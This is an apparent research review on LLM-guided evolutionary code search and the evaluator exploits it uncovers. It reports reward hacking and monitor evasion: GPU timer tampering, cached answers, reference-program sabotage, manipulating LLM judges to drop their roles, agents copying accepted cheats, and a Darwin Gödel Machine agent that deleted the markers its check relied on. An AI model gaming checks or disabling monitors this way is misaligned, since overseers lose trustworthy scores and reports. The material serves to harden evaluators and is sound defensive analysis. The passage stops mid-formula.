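If search can build a result from small steps, a weak model might do as well as a strong one. Georgiev and colleagues tested this on an autocorrelation inequality, a problem in analysis where the aim is to improve a numerical bound. They ran AlphaEvolve 50 times with a cheap model and 20 times with one that cost roughly 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still more economical, and beating the best published bound with it cost a few dollars.

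On a harder problem, about geometric objects called Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. More calls can make up for a weaker model when each step is within its reach, but not when it has almost no chance of producing a necessary step, even with an archive. Georgiev and colleagues also saw runs that used only expensive models do worse than runs that occasionally included cheap ones, perhaps because the cheap models contributed different ideas.

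How well a model does in a single attempt is also an imperfect guide to how useful it is in evolutionary search. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), which studies the paths such searches take, concludes that a model's general capability and its effectiveness at improving existing candidates are distinct skills. Testers can't safely assume that a ranking of models by single-attempt scores will hold under evolutionary search.

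### Evolution against simpler methods

How much evolution adds on real tasks depends on whether they break down into steps like those in the two-step example. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve against a version without evolution, which gave the model the same initial program every time. The version without evolution did clearly worse with the same computing budget on both test problems, matrix multiplication and an arrangement of spheres.

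Independent comparisons have been less favourable. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared evolutionary systems with two simple methods, plain repeated sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. The second method generates a batch of programs, puts a random selection of those that ran successfully into the next prompts, and repeats this for a few rounds. It doesn't use scores to choose which programs to include.

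They gave each method $20 worth of model calls on each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so they mainly compared against ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may account for some of these results.

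On one of the nine problems, an uncertainty inequality where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482. The researchers' change to the evaluator lowered the bound about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve had, whichever search method was used.

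In another test, the methods had to design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions. These scaffolds are similar to the agent code that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves for itself. Each search picked the scaffold that scored highest on a small set of questions from 2024. On the 2025 questions, every winner's accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points, while a simple majority vote lost only about five. The winning scaffolds also scored lower when the researchers retested them on the 2024 questions with more repetitions, which showed that the searches had mostly picked scaffolds that scored well by luck. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was no better than the one from repeated sampling.

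The last test used ten machine learning competitions, with 24 hours for each. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, on six of them, and repeated sampling did so on three. Like evolutionary search, sequential sampling feeds earlier programs back to the model, and it was the stronger of the two simple methods both here and on the mathematical problems. The paper therefore casts doubt on the more elaborate methods for choosing parents and keeping them diverse, but not on feeding earlier programs back to the model.

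*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) went further and removed nearly all of that machinery. Its method keeps only the best program so far, asks the model for up to 512 edits of it, and replaces it if one of the edits scores at least as well. The paper compared this with repeated edits of the original program, using the same number of model outputs. On circle packing, which means fitting 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. One run set a record among published methods after 14 rounds, or about 7,000 outputs, with an open model of only 20 billion parameters. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, the methods did about equally well. Keeping only the best program can therefore be enough to set a record without islands, but on some tasks it hardly helps.

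### Counting tokens instead of programs

Comparisons like these usually give each method the same number of candidate programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that this favours evolution, because its prompts use more tokens. An evolutionary prompt contains the program to edit and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run, while a fresh sample needs only the task description.

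One comparison covered 600 evolutionary runs with GPT-5 mini, using three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. The baseline was 8,000 independent samples per task. Each evolved candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens and each independent sample between 4,000 and 6,000, so the same number of tokens produced roughly six times as many independent samples as evolved candidates. With equal token budgets, the best evolved score was at most 5% above the best sampled score in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, it was 23% to 28% higher.

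With exploits included, one system appeared to beat sampling by a factor of five on a task about scheduling database transactions. Its best program scheduled three of the 300 transactions and skipped the rest, and the evaluator accepted this. Excluding such programs reduced the advantage to 2%. The exploit also spread through the archive. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. The share of exploits in an evolutionary run is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model produces one unprompted, because once the search finds an exploit, it keeps giving the model that exploit to edit.

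A 5% margin can also matter more than it seems. On circle packing, two of the evolutionary systems beat sampling by 4%, over fifty times the margin by which AlphaEvolve beat the previous record. If a safety decision depends on whether a system reaches a threshold, it matters more whether the threshold lies between the two scores than what their ratio is.

### Where evolution still wins

The three large advantages in the token comparison all came from the Heilbronn problem, in which a program places points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that in this task, editing a good program can keep improving it over many steps. On the other four tasks, sampling a new program worked almost as well as editing an existing one and used far fewer tokens.

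The comparison stops at about a fifth of the tokens that the evolutionary runs used, because the pool of independent samples ran out. By that point, sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks while the evolutionary scores were still rising, so the reported margins probably understate evolution's advantage in longer searches.

Evolution's advantage over sampling depends on the model as well as the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave much the same results as GPT-5 mini on the two mathematical tasks. But on a task about routing data between cloud regions, evolution beat sampling by 53% to 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while it made almost no difference with GPT-5 mini.

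Records of individual searches suggest that most successful paths are short. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) traced the best program in each of 121 runs back to its starting point. Each run had 100 rounds, but the median path had only six steps in mathematics and four in competitive programming, and most of the other rounds contributed nothing to the best program. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Some paths are longer, and Novikov and colleagues show one set of changes behind AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication that took 15 successive edits.

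Repeated sampling can be very unlikely to find even a four-step path if each step is rare. At 1% per step, a direct attempt would succeed once in 100 million tries. But if the steps are common, or a model can skip straight to the end, repeated sampling will also find the result, often for less money. A tester can't distinguish these cases from the number of steps alone, and would have to measure how likely each step was given the program before it.

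How an operator divides the budget also affects the result. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) varied the number and length of separate runs for the same three systems. On the data-routing task, the system that came last with a single run came first with forty. On a task about serving language models, one system did best with runs of 60 rounds, and its remaining 140 rounds would have been better used for new runs. A tester who tries one evolutionary system once, with one budget, may therefore badly misjudge what evolution can get from a model. Nobody yet knows how to predict the best division for a new task without trying many.

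## Exploits that search has found in its own evaluators

Researchers who run large searches often learn about a flaw in their evaluator from the winning candidate. Published cases include numerical checks that allowed small errors, requirements that no code enforced, timers and tests that a candidate could interfere with, and language models that failed on unusual messages.

Most of these accounts are case reports. They show that exploits occur but not how often, because few researchers say how many searches they ran, and nobody can count the exploits that went unnoticed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of AI systems behaving in unexpected ways. The anecdotes were chosen for being surprising, so they can't be used to estimate a rate either. But 16 of them were new accounts from the scientists involved, which suggests that many such cases are never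 published.

### Loose numerical checks

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited weaknesses in the set-up instead of solving the problem. This happened, for example, when a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. A computer can test such a condition only at a limited number of points, so a function can pass even if it is negative somewhere between them.

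Terence Tao (2025), one of the paper's four authors, gives a geometric example in *math discovery at scale*. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equally far away. The first version of the evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places, and AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points in almost the same place. If the points form two tight clusters of four, for example, the distances from any point to the four in the other cluster differ so little that the evaluator counts them as equal.

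The first evaluator would have produced a false counterexample, so Georgiev and colleagues changed the score to penalize clustering. They scaled each polygon to the same overall size, then divided the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. Moving points together shortens that side, which worsens the score. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none with four.

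Georgiev and colleagues took similar precautions in other problems. One was to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders so that each touches all the others. AlphaEvolve could have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the evaluator required them to touch inside a box of fixed size. Another was the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve supplied a path as a list of positions, and the evaluator computed the largest shape that could follow it. If the evaluator had checked only the listed positions, the shape could have passed through a wall while moving from one to the next. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the shape that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout.

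This caution did little harm to the results. AlphaEvolve still recovered the known best sofa to within 0.02%. For a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a proven volume of at least 1.81, less than 2% below the researchers' best estimate of its true volume, 1.84. The proven figure also exceeded their estimate of 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

### Requirements that no code enforced

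An evaluator can also calculate everything correctly and still leave out part of the task. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to evolve policies for saving memory in language models. While a model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. An eviction policy is a rule for deciding which of these results to throw away. The evaluator measured how well a model answered questions about long texts using only what remained in the cache.

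In one run, the model that edited the programs left out a short piece of code that cut the ranked list of tokens to the top k, so the policy kept every token. A model with its whole cache answers better than one that has lost most of it, so the policy got a very high score. The same kind of omission let a program in the previous section's token comparison schedule only three of 300 transactions.

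Poudel and colleagues responded by tightening what they call the output contract, the conditions a policy must meet before it gets any score. A policy that selects individual tokens must now return exactly the permitted number, with no repeats. The evaluator treats a violation as invalid output, which prevents the program from becoming a parent in an evolutionary search. A poor score alone would not prevent this.

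The new contract is looser for policies that keep or discard tokens in blocks. Rounding to whole blocks changes the number of tokens kept, so the block selector sets that number, and the contract checks only that the result isn't empty, contains no repeats and has the same length for every item in a batch. By that description, the guarantee for these policies depends on the quality of the selector.

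This exploit required no planning because a single deletion produced it, and a random edit to working code may well delete something. Anyone who writes an evaluator for an evolutionary search therefore has to consider what would happen if any given line of the program were deleted.

### Timers and test code

Code for graphics chips has produced the best-documented exploits, since the score is a measured time and the candidate code often runs alongside the timing code. *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, contains 235 problems that each require a faster version of some calculation. To produce strong reference solutions, its developers ran several agents on each problem, collected the solutions that passed, and gave them to the next group of agents to build on. This was a search with a shared archive, though with a limited number of rounds.

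Automatic checks and a judge model flagged 589 of the submissions, or 14.5%. The four most common exploits account for nearly all of them.

| What the program did | Submissions flagged | Share of all submissions | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precision than the problem required | 259 | 6.4% | Tighter limits on numerical error |
| Replaced the function that reads the timer | 134 | 3.3% | Checking that the function hasn't changed |
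| Moved work to a queue that the timer missed | 100 | 2.5% | Banning extra queues |
| Saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during timing | 67 | 1.6% | Fresh inputs and memory addresses for each run |

Unlike most accounts, this one includes the total number of submissions, but the rate describes one set of agents working on one kind of task. It also depends on what the developers counted as an exploit. Lower precision is a common and legitimate way to speed up a program, and *SOL-ExecBench* permits it in some problems if the errors stay small. Without the lower-precision category, the share of flagged submissions falls to about 8%.

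One less common exploit involved a feature that records a program's operations so that the chip can replay them quickly. The first run did the calculation and left the correct answer in memory, so it passed the correctness check. But the recording missed the main calculation, so the timed replays did almost nothing and left the old answer in place. The developers call this exploit particularly sophisticated, but they attribute it to the program failing to pass one setting to a library, which could have been an ordinary bug.

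The developers also calculated the shortest time in which the chip could finish each task. If a program beats that limit, they review both the program and the calculation. This check would catch the near-zero time in the report's opening example, but not a program that used the same trick to cut its recorded time by a believable 20%.

*SOL-ExecBench* cites 2025 work by Robert Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI, a Japanese company, who had already observed optimising agents exploiting loopholes in their evaluation environment.

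A candidate can also tamper with the program it is compared with. KernelBench, an older benchmark for GPU code, measures speedup as the reference program's time divided by the candidate's. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told agents to look for exploits in it. One agent left its own program alone and made the reference program do so much useless work that the reported speedup was 93,862 times. The agents that found this trick had read the evaluator's source code. Agents that hadn't read it failed to find the trick in all 49 attempts, which is consistent with a success rate of up to about 6%.

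### Language models inside the evaluator

Some evaluators use a language model to answer questions, play a role or judge a result. Georgiev and colleagues tried this in two experiments they describe as somewhat artificial, and the search learned to manipulate the models in both.

In one experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program earned 1,000 units of an imaginary currency for a correct answer. It could pay one unit to learn the function's value at a point, or ten to question an "oracle", a language model that knew the function. The researchers had told the oracle to answer simple questions and never to reveal the whole function. Eventually, AlphaEvolve found a way of phrasing questions that sometimes made the oracle restate the function. From then on, the best programs were the ones that got it to do so fastest.

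The researchers fixed this by accepting only "yes" or "no" from the oracle and counting any other reply as "yes". This closed the leak, but the oracle still made mistakes, especially about complicated functions. The resulting programs did better than programs that couldn't ask questions, but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

The second experiment was a logic puzzle about three guards, one who always tells the truth, one who always lies and one who does either depending on the question. A program could ask two questions before choosing one of three doors, and the best door hid $110. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won the $110 every time. But the language models playing the guards made mistakes on the convoluted questions, so the strategy earned only $83 on average. The search then reworded the questions more clearly, which raised the average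 to $94. In its notes, AlphaEvolve then proposed attacking the simulation instead of playing by the puzzle's rules. Later programs told the guards in various ways to drop their roles, and the last of them earned the full $110.

The average payout was a graded score, so each manipulation that worked slightly better scored slightly higher, and the next program could build on it.

The size of the search also affected the choice of judge. Scoring one program took 72 model calls in the guard puzzle and hundreds in the guessing game, so the researchers could afford only very cheap models, which made mistakes and were easy to manipulate. Anyone who scores thousands of candidates with a language model faces the same trade-off, because a larger search has more chances to exploit the judge's mistakes and leaves less money for each judgement.

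### How one inflated score takes over a search

An exploit spoils the result of best-of-N sampling without affecting the other candidates, but in an evolutionary search, most later candidates can descend from it.

FunSearch's selection rule, described in the previous section, shows how quickly this can happen. The probability that it picks a group of programs is proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score. Suppose T is 0.1, 20 groups of honest programs all score about 2.63, and an exploit scores 3.13. The exploit is then exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, times as likely to be picked as any one honest group. It becomes the parent in about 88% of draws (148 out of 168), although its score is only 19% higher.

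Other selection rules give similar results. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, an evolutionary system tested on circle packing. Vesper has five islands with at most five programs each. In 70% of draws, it takes the parent from the top 20% of an island, which is the single best program when the island is full. An exploit with an inflated score therefore becomes the parent in 70% of draws on its island as soon as it arrives. Vesper also copies the best programs to neighbouring islands after every 50 new programs, so the exploit could reach all five islands within about 100 programs.

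Ishibashi and colleagues ran Vesper with and without a second agent that reviewed each program and removed exploits. Without the reviewer, the stronger of two OpenAI models they tested produced programs with recorded scores above ten billion. No valid arrangement of circles can score anywhere near that, so the top-ranked programs were clearly exploits.

The exploits' effect on the legitimate results was less clear. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the reviewer improved the search with the stronger model, but their figures don't support this. They discarded all scores above 3 from the runs without a reviewer, and the best remaining score was 2.63599. The runs with a reviewer matched this score in one setting and reached only 2.63110 in the other. Vesper takes 30% of its parents from the lower-ranked programs, which may have preserved a lineage that did not use the exploits. With two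 runs per setting, chance could also explain the difference.

The researchers could discard the inflated scores only because a score of 3 is known to be impossible for 26 circles. An exploit that scored 2.64 would have looked like a new record even on this problem, and nobody would know which scores to rule out on a new one.

### Agents copy exploits they can see

Exploits can also spread by imitation, because an evolutionary prompt shows the model earlier programs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how strongly agents copy cheats they can see. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents in a team could also read a record of their teammates' code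 submissions, each marked accepted or rejected.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but in teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too. To test the effect of the "accepted" label, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only how the record described it. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 96% copied it. When an added line reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% still copied it. Most agents also copied the cheat when it was marked as rejected.

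A competent reviewer didn't stop the copying either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, still cheated. Vaid gives two explanations that could both be true. One is that the "accepted" label works as permission, which is why it makes such a difference. The other is that the cheat shows agents how to pass a test that honest code fails, whether or not it was accepted.

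The cheats also spread through larger groups. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

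Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Behavior also depended on the problem, and on a second one all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In these experiments, only code that cheated could pass. Most searches give honest programs some chance of a good score, so the incentive to cheat may be weaker there. But an evolutionary prompt usually presents an earlier program as something to improve on, which encourages copying more directly than a teammate's record does.

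These results suggest that marking an exploit as rejected but leaving it in the archive is a poor defence for an evolutionary search. Vaid hasn't tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying, but one result suggests it might. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

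Vesper keeps flagged programs out of the pool of parents. When its agents could search a database of earlier trials, the reviewer flagged 16.6% of the stronger model's programs as exploits, compared with 7.8% without the database. Agents may have picked up ideas for exploits from the earlier trials, but two runs per setting are too few to tell.

### Testing winners on cases the search has not seen

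One common fix is to keep some tests out of the search and run them only on the winners, which catches candidates that fit only the cases they were selected on. Poudel and colleagues found such a failure in an early eviction policy. It did well when it had to discard 12% of the cache, the setting used in the search, but fell about 20 points behind existing methods when it had to discard 25%, and about 40 points behind at 83%. Georgiev and colleagues saw something similar in a tiling problem, where they scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. One winning program was optimal on all of those grids but unreliable on others.

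However, unseen cases don't help if the flaw applies to every case, as it did with the timer in the opening example. The policy that kept the whole cache would have done well on any number of new questions, but the contract catches it by counting the returned tokens, which requires no new questions.

Unseen tests also lose their value once the search uses their results. Poudel and colleagues call the second stage of their evaluation "held-out", but its result makes up three quarters of the score that determines which programs stay in the archive, so the search can adapt to those questions too. A truly separate test has to come after the search, and it becomes less independent each time someone changes the search in response to the result.

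### Exact and conservative arithmetic

Tao recommends exact arithmetic, which has no rounding error, or interval arithmetic, which gives upper and lower limits for each number's true value. When some uncertainty remains, the evaluator should assume the worst case so that candidates can't gain from rounding errors.

Exact arithmetic can limit which solutions a search can find. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues wanted to place points and lines so that as many points as possible lay on the lines. They couldn't use ordinary computer arithmetic to check whether a point lay exactly on a line, so they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the check exact but ruled out some arrangements.

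Exact arithmetic also can't show that the evaluator measures the right thing. Counting tokens involves no rounding, but the eviction policy still got its high score because nothing enforced the count. Tao notes that designing evaluators that AlphaEvolve couldn't exploit took considerable human effort, and much of that effort goes into deciding what to calculate.

### A separate reviewing agent

A reviewing agent reads the program as well as its score, so it can spot exploits that nobody wrote a rule for. In Vesper, a cheaper model reviews every program and removes the ones it judges to be exploits. The reviewer flagged none of the programs from the weaker of the study's two models, and Ishibashi and colleagues infer that more capable models produce more exploits. The evidence for this is thin, because the study used only two models and the weaker one was also the reviewer. However, the weaker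 model reached no impossible scores in the runs without a reviewer, which suggests that the reviewer wasn't overlooking blatant exploits.

Reviews use some of the token budget. Given the same number of tokens, the stronger model and no database, Vesper produced 338 programs when it reviewed them and 452 when it didn't. A reviewer can also reject legitimate work. The automatic detector in Vaid's first experiment was wrong about 22% of the submissions it flagged, although a revised version made almost no such mistakes. False alarms are particularly harmful in a search for new methods because a good program may look strange.

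A reviewer's rare mistakes also add up over a long search. A reviewer that approves one exploit in 172, like the one in Vaid's experiment, has about a 95% chance of approving at least one of 500 exploits if its mistakes are independent. An approved exploit with an inflated score then becomes a favoured parent, and its descendants may resemble it closely enough for the reviewer to approve them too. The search could also learn to write code that the reviewer tends to approve, as AlphaEvolve learned to manipulate the guards. *SOL-ExecBench* therefore adds a human review before any program becomes a new reference solution.

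### Auditing an evaluator before use

People can also look for flaws before the search begins. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated auditor that directs a coding agent. The agent first works out how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, then searches the code for eight known classes of flaw, and finally builds an exploit and runs it through the official scoring process. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

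BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks. On nine of the ten, its exploits achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The most serious flaws involved too little separation between the program under test and the evaluator. The exploit for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, was a nine-line file that the testing software loaded automatically and that changed every test result to a pass.

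Fixing the flaws proved harder than finding them. A second agent patched each benchmark, which almost always stopped the original exploits from working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The other patches failed because the benchmark's design was unsafe, for example because the agent and the evaluator ran in the same process. On four benchmarks with better designs, three rounds of attacks and patches brought the share below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

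Zhong and colleagues automated a similar process with three agents. A hacker tries to pass the evaluator without doing the task, a fixer patches the evaluator, and a solver checks that honest solutions still pass. The process then repeats with the patched version. The hacker can read the evaluator's source code, and fixes can spread to other tasks that share the same code. The researchers tested the patched evaluators with stronger models that couldn't see the source.

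On KernelBench, a stronger model's success rate fell to zero, from 62% with previously published exploits and from 76% without hints. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate fell less, from 50% to 39% with published exploits and from 39% to 17% without hints. All the KernelBench tasks in this study use the same evaluator, so work on a hundred tasks strengthened a single piece of code. Terminal-Bench tasks have many checks of their own, and repairing one does not strengthen the rest. A single task can also contain several flaws. In a task from another benchmark, agents had to set up a virtual display and found three independent ways to fake it.

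How exploitable a benchmark appears also depends on who attacks it. Both teams audited a version of Terminal-Bench with 89 tasks. BenchJack, which could read the benchmark's code, got near-perfect scores. The agents in Zhong and colleagues' initial survey had only the task descriptions and found exploits in 13 of the 89 tasks. Across the survey, they found exploits in 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%. The 16% figure is therefore a minimum for those models and that amount of effort.

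Patches can also block legitimate code. On KernelBench, the researchers saved time by using one fixed reference solution as the solver. The fixer blocked a standard tool for loading graphics code along with the real exploits, and the check missed this because the reference solution didn't use that tool. *SOL-ExecBench* deliberately makes a similar tradeoff by banning all extra queues, although some legitimate programs use them.

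The hacker-fixer loop stops when the hacker fails three times in a row, which is weak evidence that a task will withstand a search. If the attempts are independent, a hacker that succeeds 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in 5% of cases. Zhong and colleagues therefore say only that a task is robust against the current hacker. An evolutionary search with thousands of candidates makes far more attempts and can improve on partial exploits.

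## Selection for behaviour that checks fail to catch

Operators who expect exploits often add a check that removes any candidate it catches breaking a rule, as Vesper's reviewing agent does. The search then ranks the remaining candidates. If breaking the rule raises a candidate's score, the top of the ranking will tend to fill with candidates that broke it in a way the check missed. This can happen even if the model didn't consider the check when it wrote any of them.

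### A check that catches nine violators in ten

Suppose 5% of the candidates a model writes break a rule, and each of these outscores every honest candidate. A check catches 90% of the rule-breaking candidates and never flags an honest one. The undetected 10% then make up 0.5% of all draws. By the coverage formula, a best-of-200 search has a 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%, chance of drawing at least one of them and therefore returning one.

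| Draws | Violator wins, no check | Violator wins, check catches 90% | Violator wins, check catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 64% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 200 | over 99.99% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 2,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 63% |

A check that catches 90% of violators lets the operator draw about ten times as many candidates at the same risk, and one that catches 99% allows about a hundred times as many. To keep the risk at 5% with 200 draws, the check would have to catch 99.5% of violators. With 10,000 draws, it would have to catch 99.99%.

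An inspector who reads 50 random candidates from those that passed will probably miss the problem. Only about one in 191 breaks the rule, so there is a 77% chance that none of the 50 does. An inspector who read only the winners would find one that breaks the rule in most searches, because winners are not picked at random.

### When the assumptions fail

The 63% figure assumes that every draw is independent and has the same chance of breaking the rule. Suppose instead that the 5% is an average over ten tasks, with a rate of 50% on one task and zero on the other nine. A search with 200 draws then returns a violator almost every time on that one task and never on the others. The risk averaged over all ten tasks falls to 10%, but an operator who mostly runs the one bad task still gets a violator on most runs.

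In an evolutionary search, draws depend on one another because candidates that pass the check become parents. Whether a missed violator's descendants also pass depends on why the check missed it. A judge model whose verdicts vary from run to run may miss one violation in ten by chance. An edited copy of a missed violator would then face the same 90% risk of removal as its parent did, and running the judge twice on every candidate would cut undetected violators from 0.5% to 0.05% of draws. But if the check detects only certain forms of the violation, a second run catches nothing new, and most descendants that keep the undetected form will also pass. Selection can build only on inherited traits, so a blind spot of this kind is much more dangerous in an evolutionary search than random errors at the same average rate.

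The example also assumes that violations outscore honest candidates. If they had the same average score and spread as honest candidates, they would win about 0.5% of searches at any budget. If they scored worse, a larger search would return them less often, even with no check. If only some scored well, the risk would depend on how many beat the best honest candidate. If one violation in ten did so and the rest scored poorly, the risk with 200 draws would fall from 63% to 9.5%. If an operator can change the task so that breaking the rule doesn't raise the score, that may therefore reduce the risk more than improving the check.

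Finally, the share of violations that the check misses can change. People who read the winners and repair the check after each search will reduce it, although each repair covers only the kinds of violation found so far. The share can also grow, because the catch rate may be lower for the few highest-scoring violations than for the ordinary ones it was measured on, and because in some pipelines a candidate can alter the records that the check reads.

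### An agent that removed the records

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, report a case of that last kind. Their system evolves the scaffold of a coding agent and leaves the model inside it unchanged. Each iteration picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The system tests the new agent and archives it if it can still edit code. In the main experiment, 80 iterations raised the success rate on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%.

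In a separate run, the researchers used the system to stop agents from reporting tool use that never happened. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agents, sometimes wrote a command and its supposed output as plain text without running anything. In one log, its output stated that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them.

To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to its record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, it had imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each, it could earn up to one point for not inventing tool use and, if it invented none, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average across tasks, so a perfect agent would get 2.0. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers,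 and hid the checking code while the agents modified themselves.

Zhang and colleagues single out two agents from the run, which lasted 150 iterations. Agent 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67, and partly solved the underlying problem. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the text when the agent determined that no tool had run. Agent 114 reached 2.0 after only two modifications. The second removed the markers from the record, so the check had nothing to detect, but the agent hadn't solved the problem. An operator who simply took the top-scoring agent would have chosen the one that disabled the check over the one with a real partial solution.

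The published code doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the check. A comment in it describes the change as a move from text markers to a structured format, which is routine tidying. The instruction to leave the markers alone makes that explanation less convincing. However, the system scored the agent by its results, so a deliberate evasion and a careless rewrite would have received the same 2.0.

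Zhang and colleagues found that such results were more frequent when the agents could see the checking code. They give no rates, so it's unclear how much hiding the code helped. The finding is plausible because in the KernelBench audit, only agents that had read the evaluator's source found the trick of slowing down the reference program. Hiding the code makes it harder for a model to plan around a check, but it doesn't stop the search from giving a high score to an agent that disables the check by accident.

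### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Selection can also produce evasion in programs that cannot plan. Dharna and colleagues retell a case from research by Claus Wilke, Charles Ofria and others, who published a 2001 study of how digital organisms evolve at high mutation rates. These organisms are short programs that copy themselves, with occasional mutations, inside a software world called Avida.

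The researchers wanted to study how organisms come to tolerate mutations, without the organisms also evolving to copy themselves faster. Ofria set the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then started to rise. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), an earlier collection of such anecdotes, explains that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. They therefore appeared not to replicate during the test, but copied quickly everywhere else. Ofria then varied the test inputs to match those in the normal environment. This helped, but speeds kept rising because organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their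 copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

The check created the pressure to evade it, because without the deletions, an organism that froze on the test inputs would have had no advantage over one that didn't. Avida also had many generations to refine the trick, whereas a search with a language model may run for only a few hundred attempts. But a model trained on a large share of the world's code produces better ideas than random mutation of a short program, so a search with a model may need far fewer attempts to find something similar.

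### Rewards and an imperfect monitor

Training can favour undetected violations too, because it makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, sets out the incentives, starting from the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack even though it appeared to understand its safety instructions. The analysis has four premises:

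1. During training, the agent receives a reward for accomplishing its mission.
2. It receives a penalty when a monitor detects a safety violation.
3. The monitor is imperfect, so some violations bring no penalty.
4. In some situations, breaking the rules yields more expected reward, after penalties, than respecting them.

Baum argues that training in those situations can favour a model that treats safety rules as obstacles to get around instead of as evidence about what their authors wanted.

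Most of the argument rests on the fourth premise. Let R be the reward for the mission, C the penalty, d the chance of detection, and g the amount by which a violation raises the chance of success. If the agent keeps the mission reward even when the monitor catches it, a violation pays when

gR > dC

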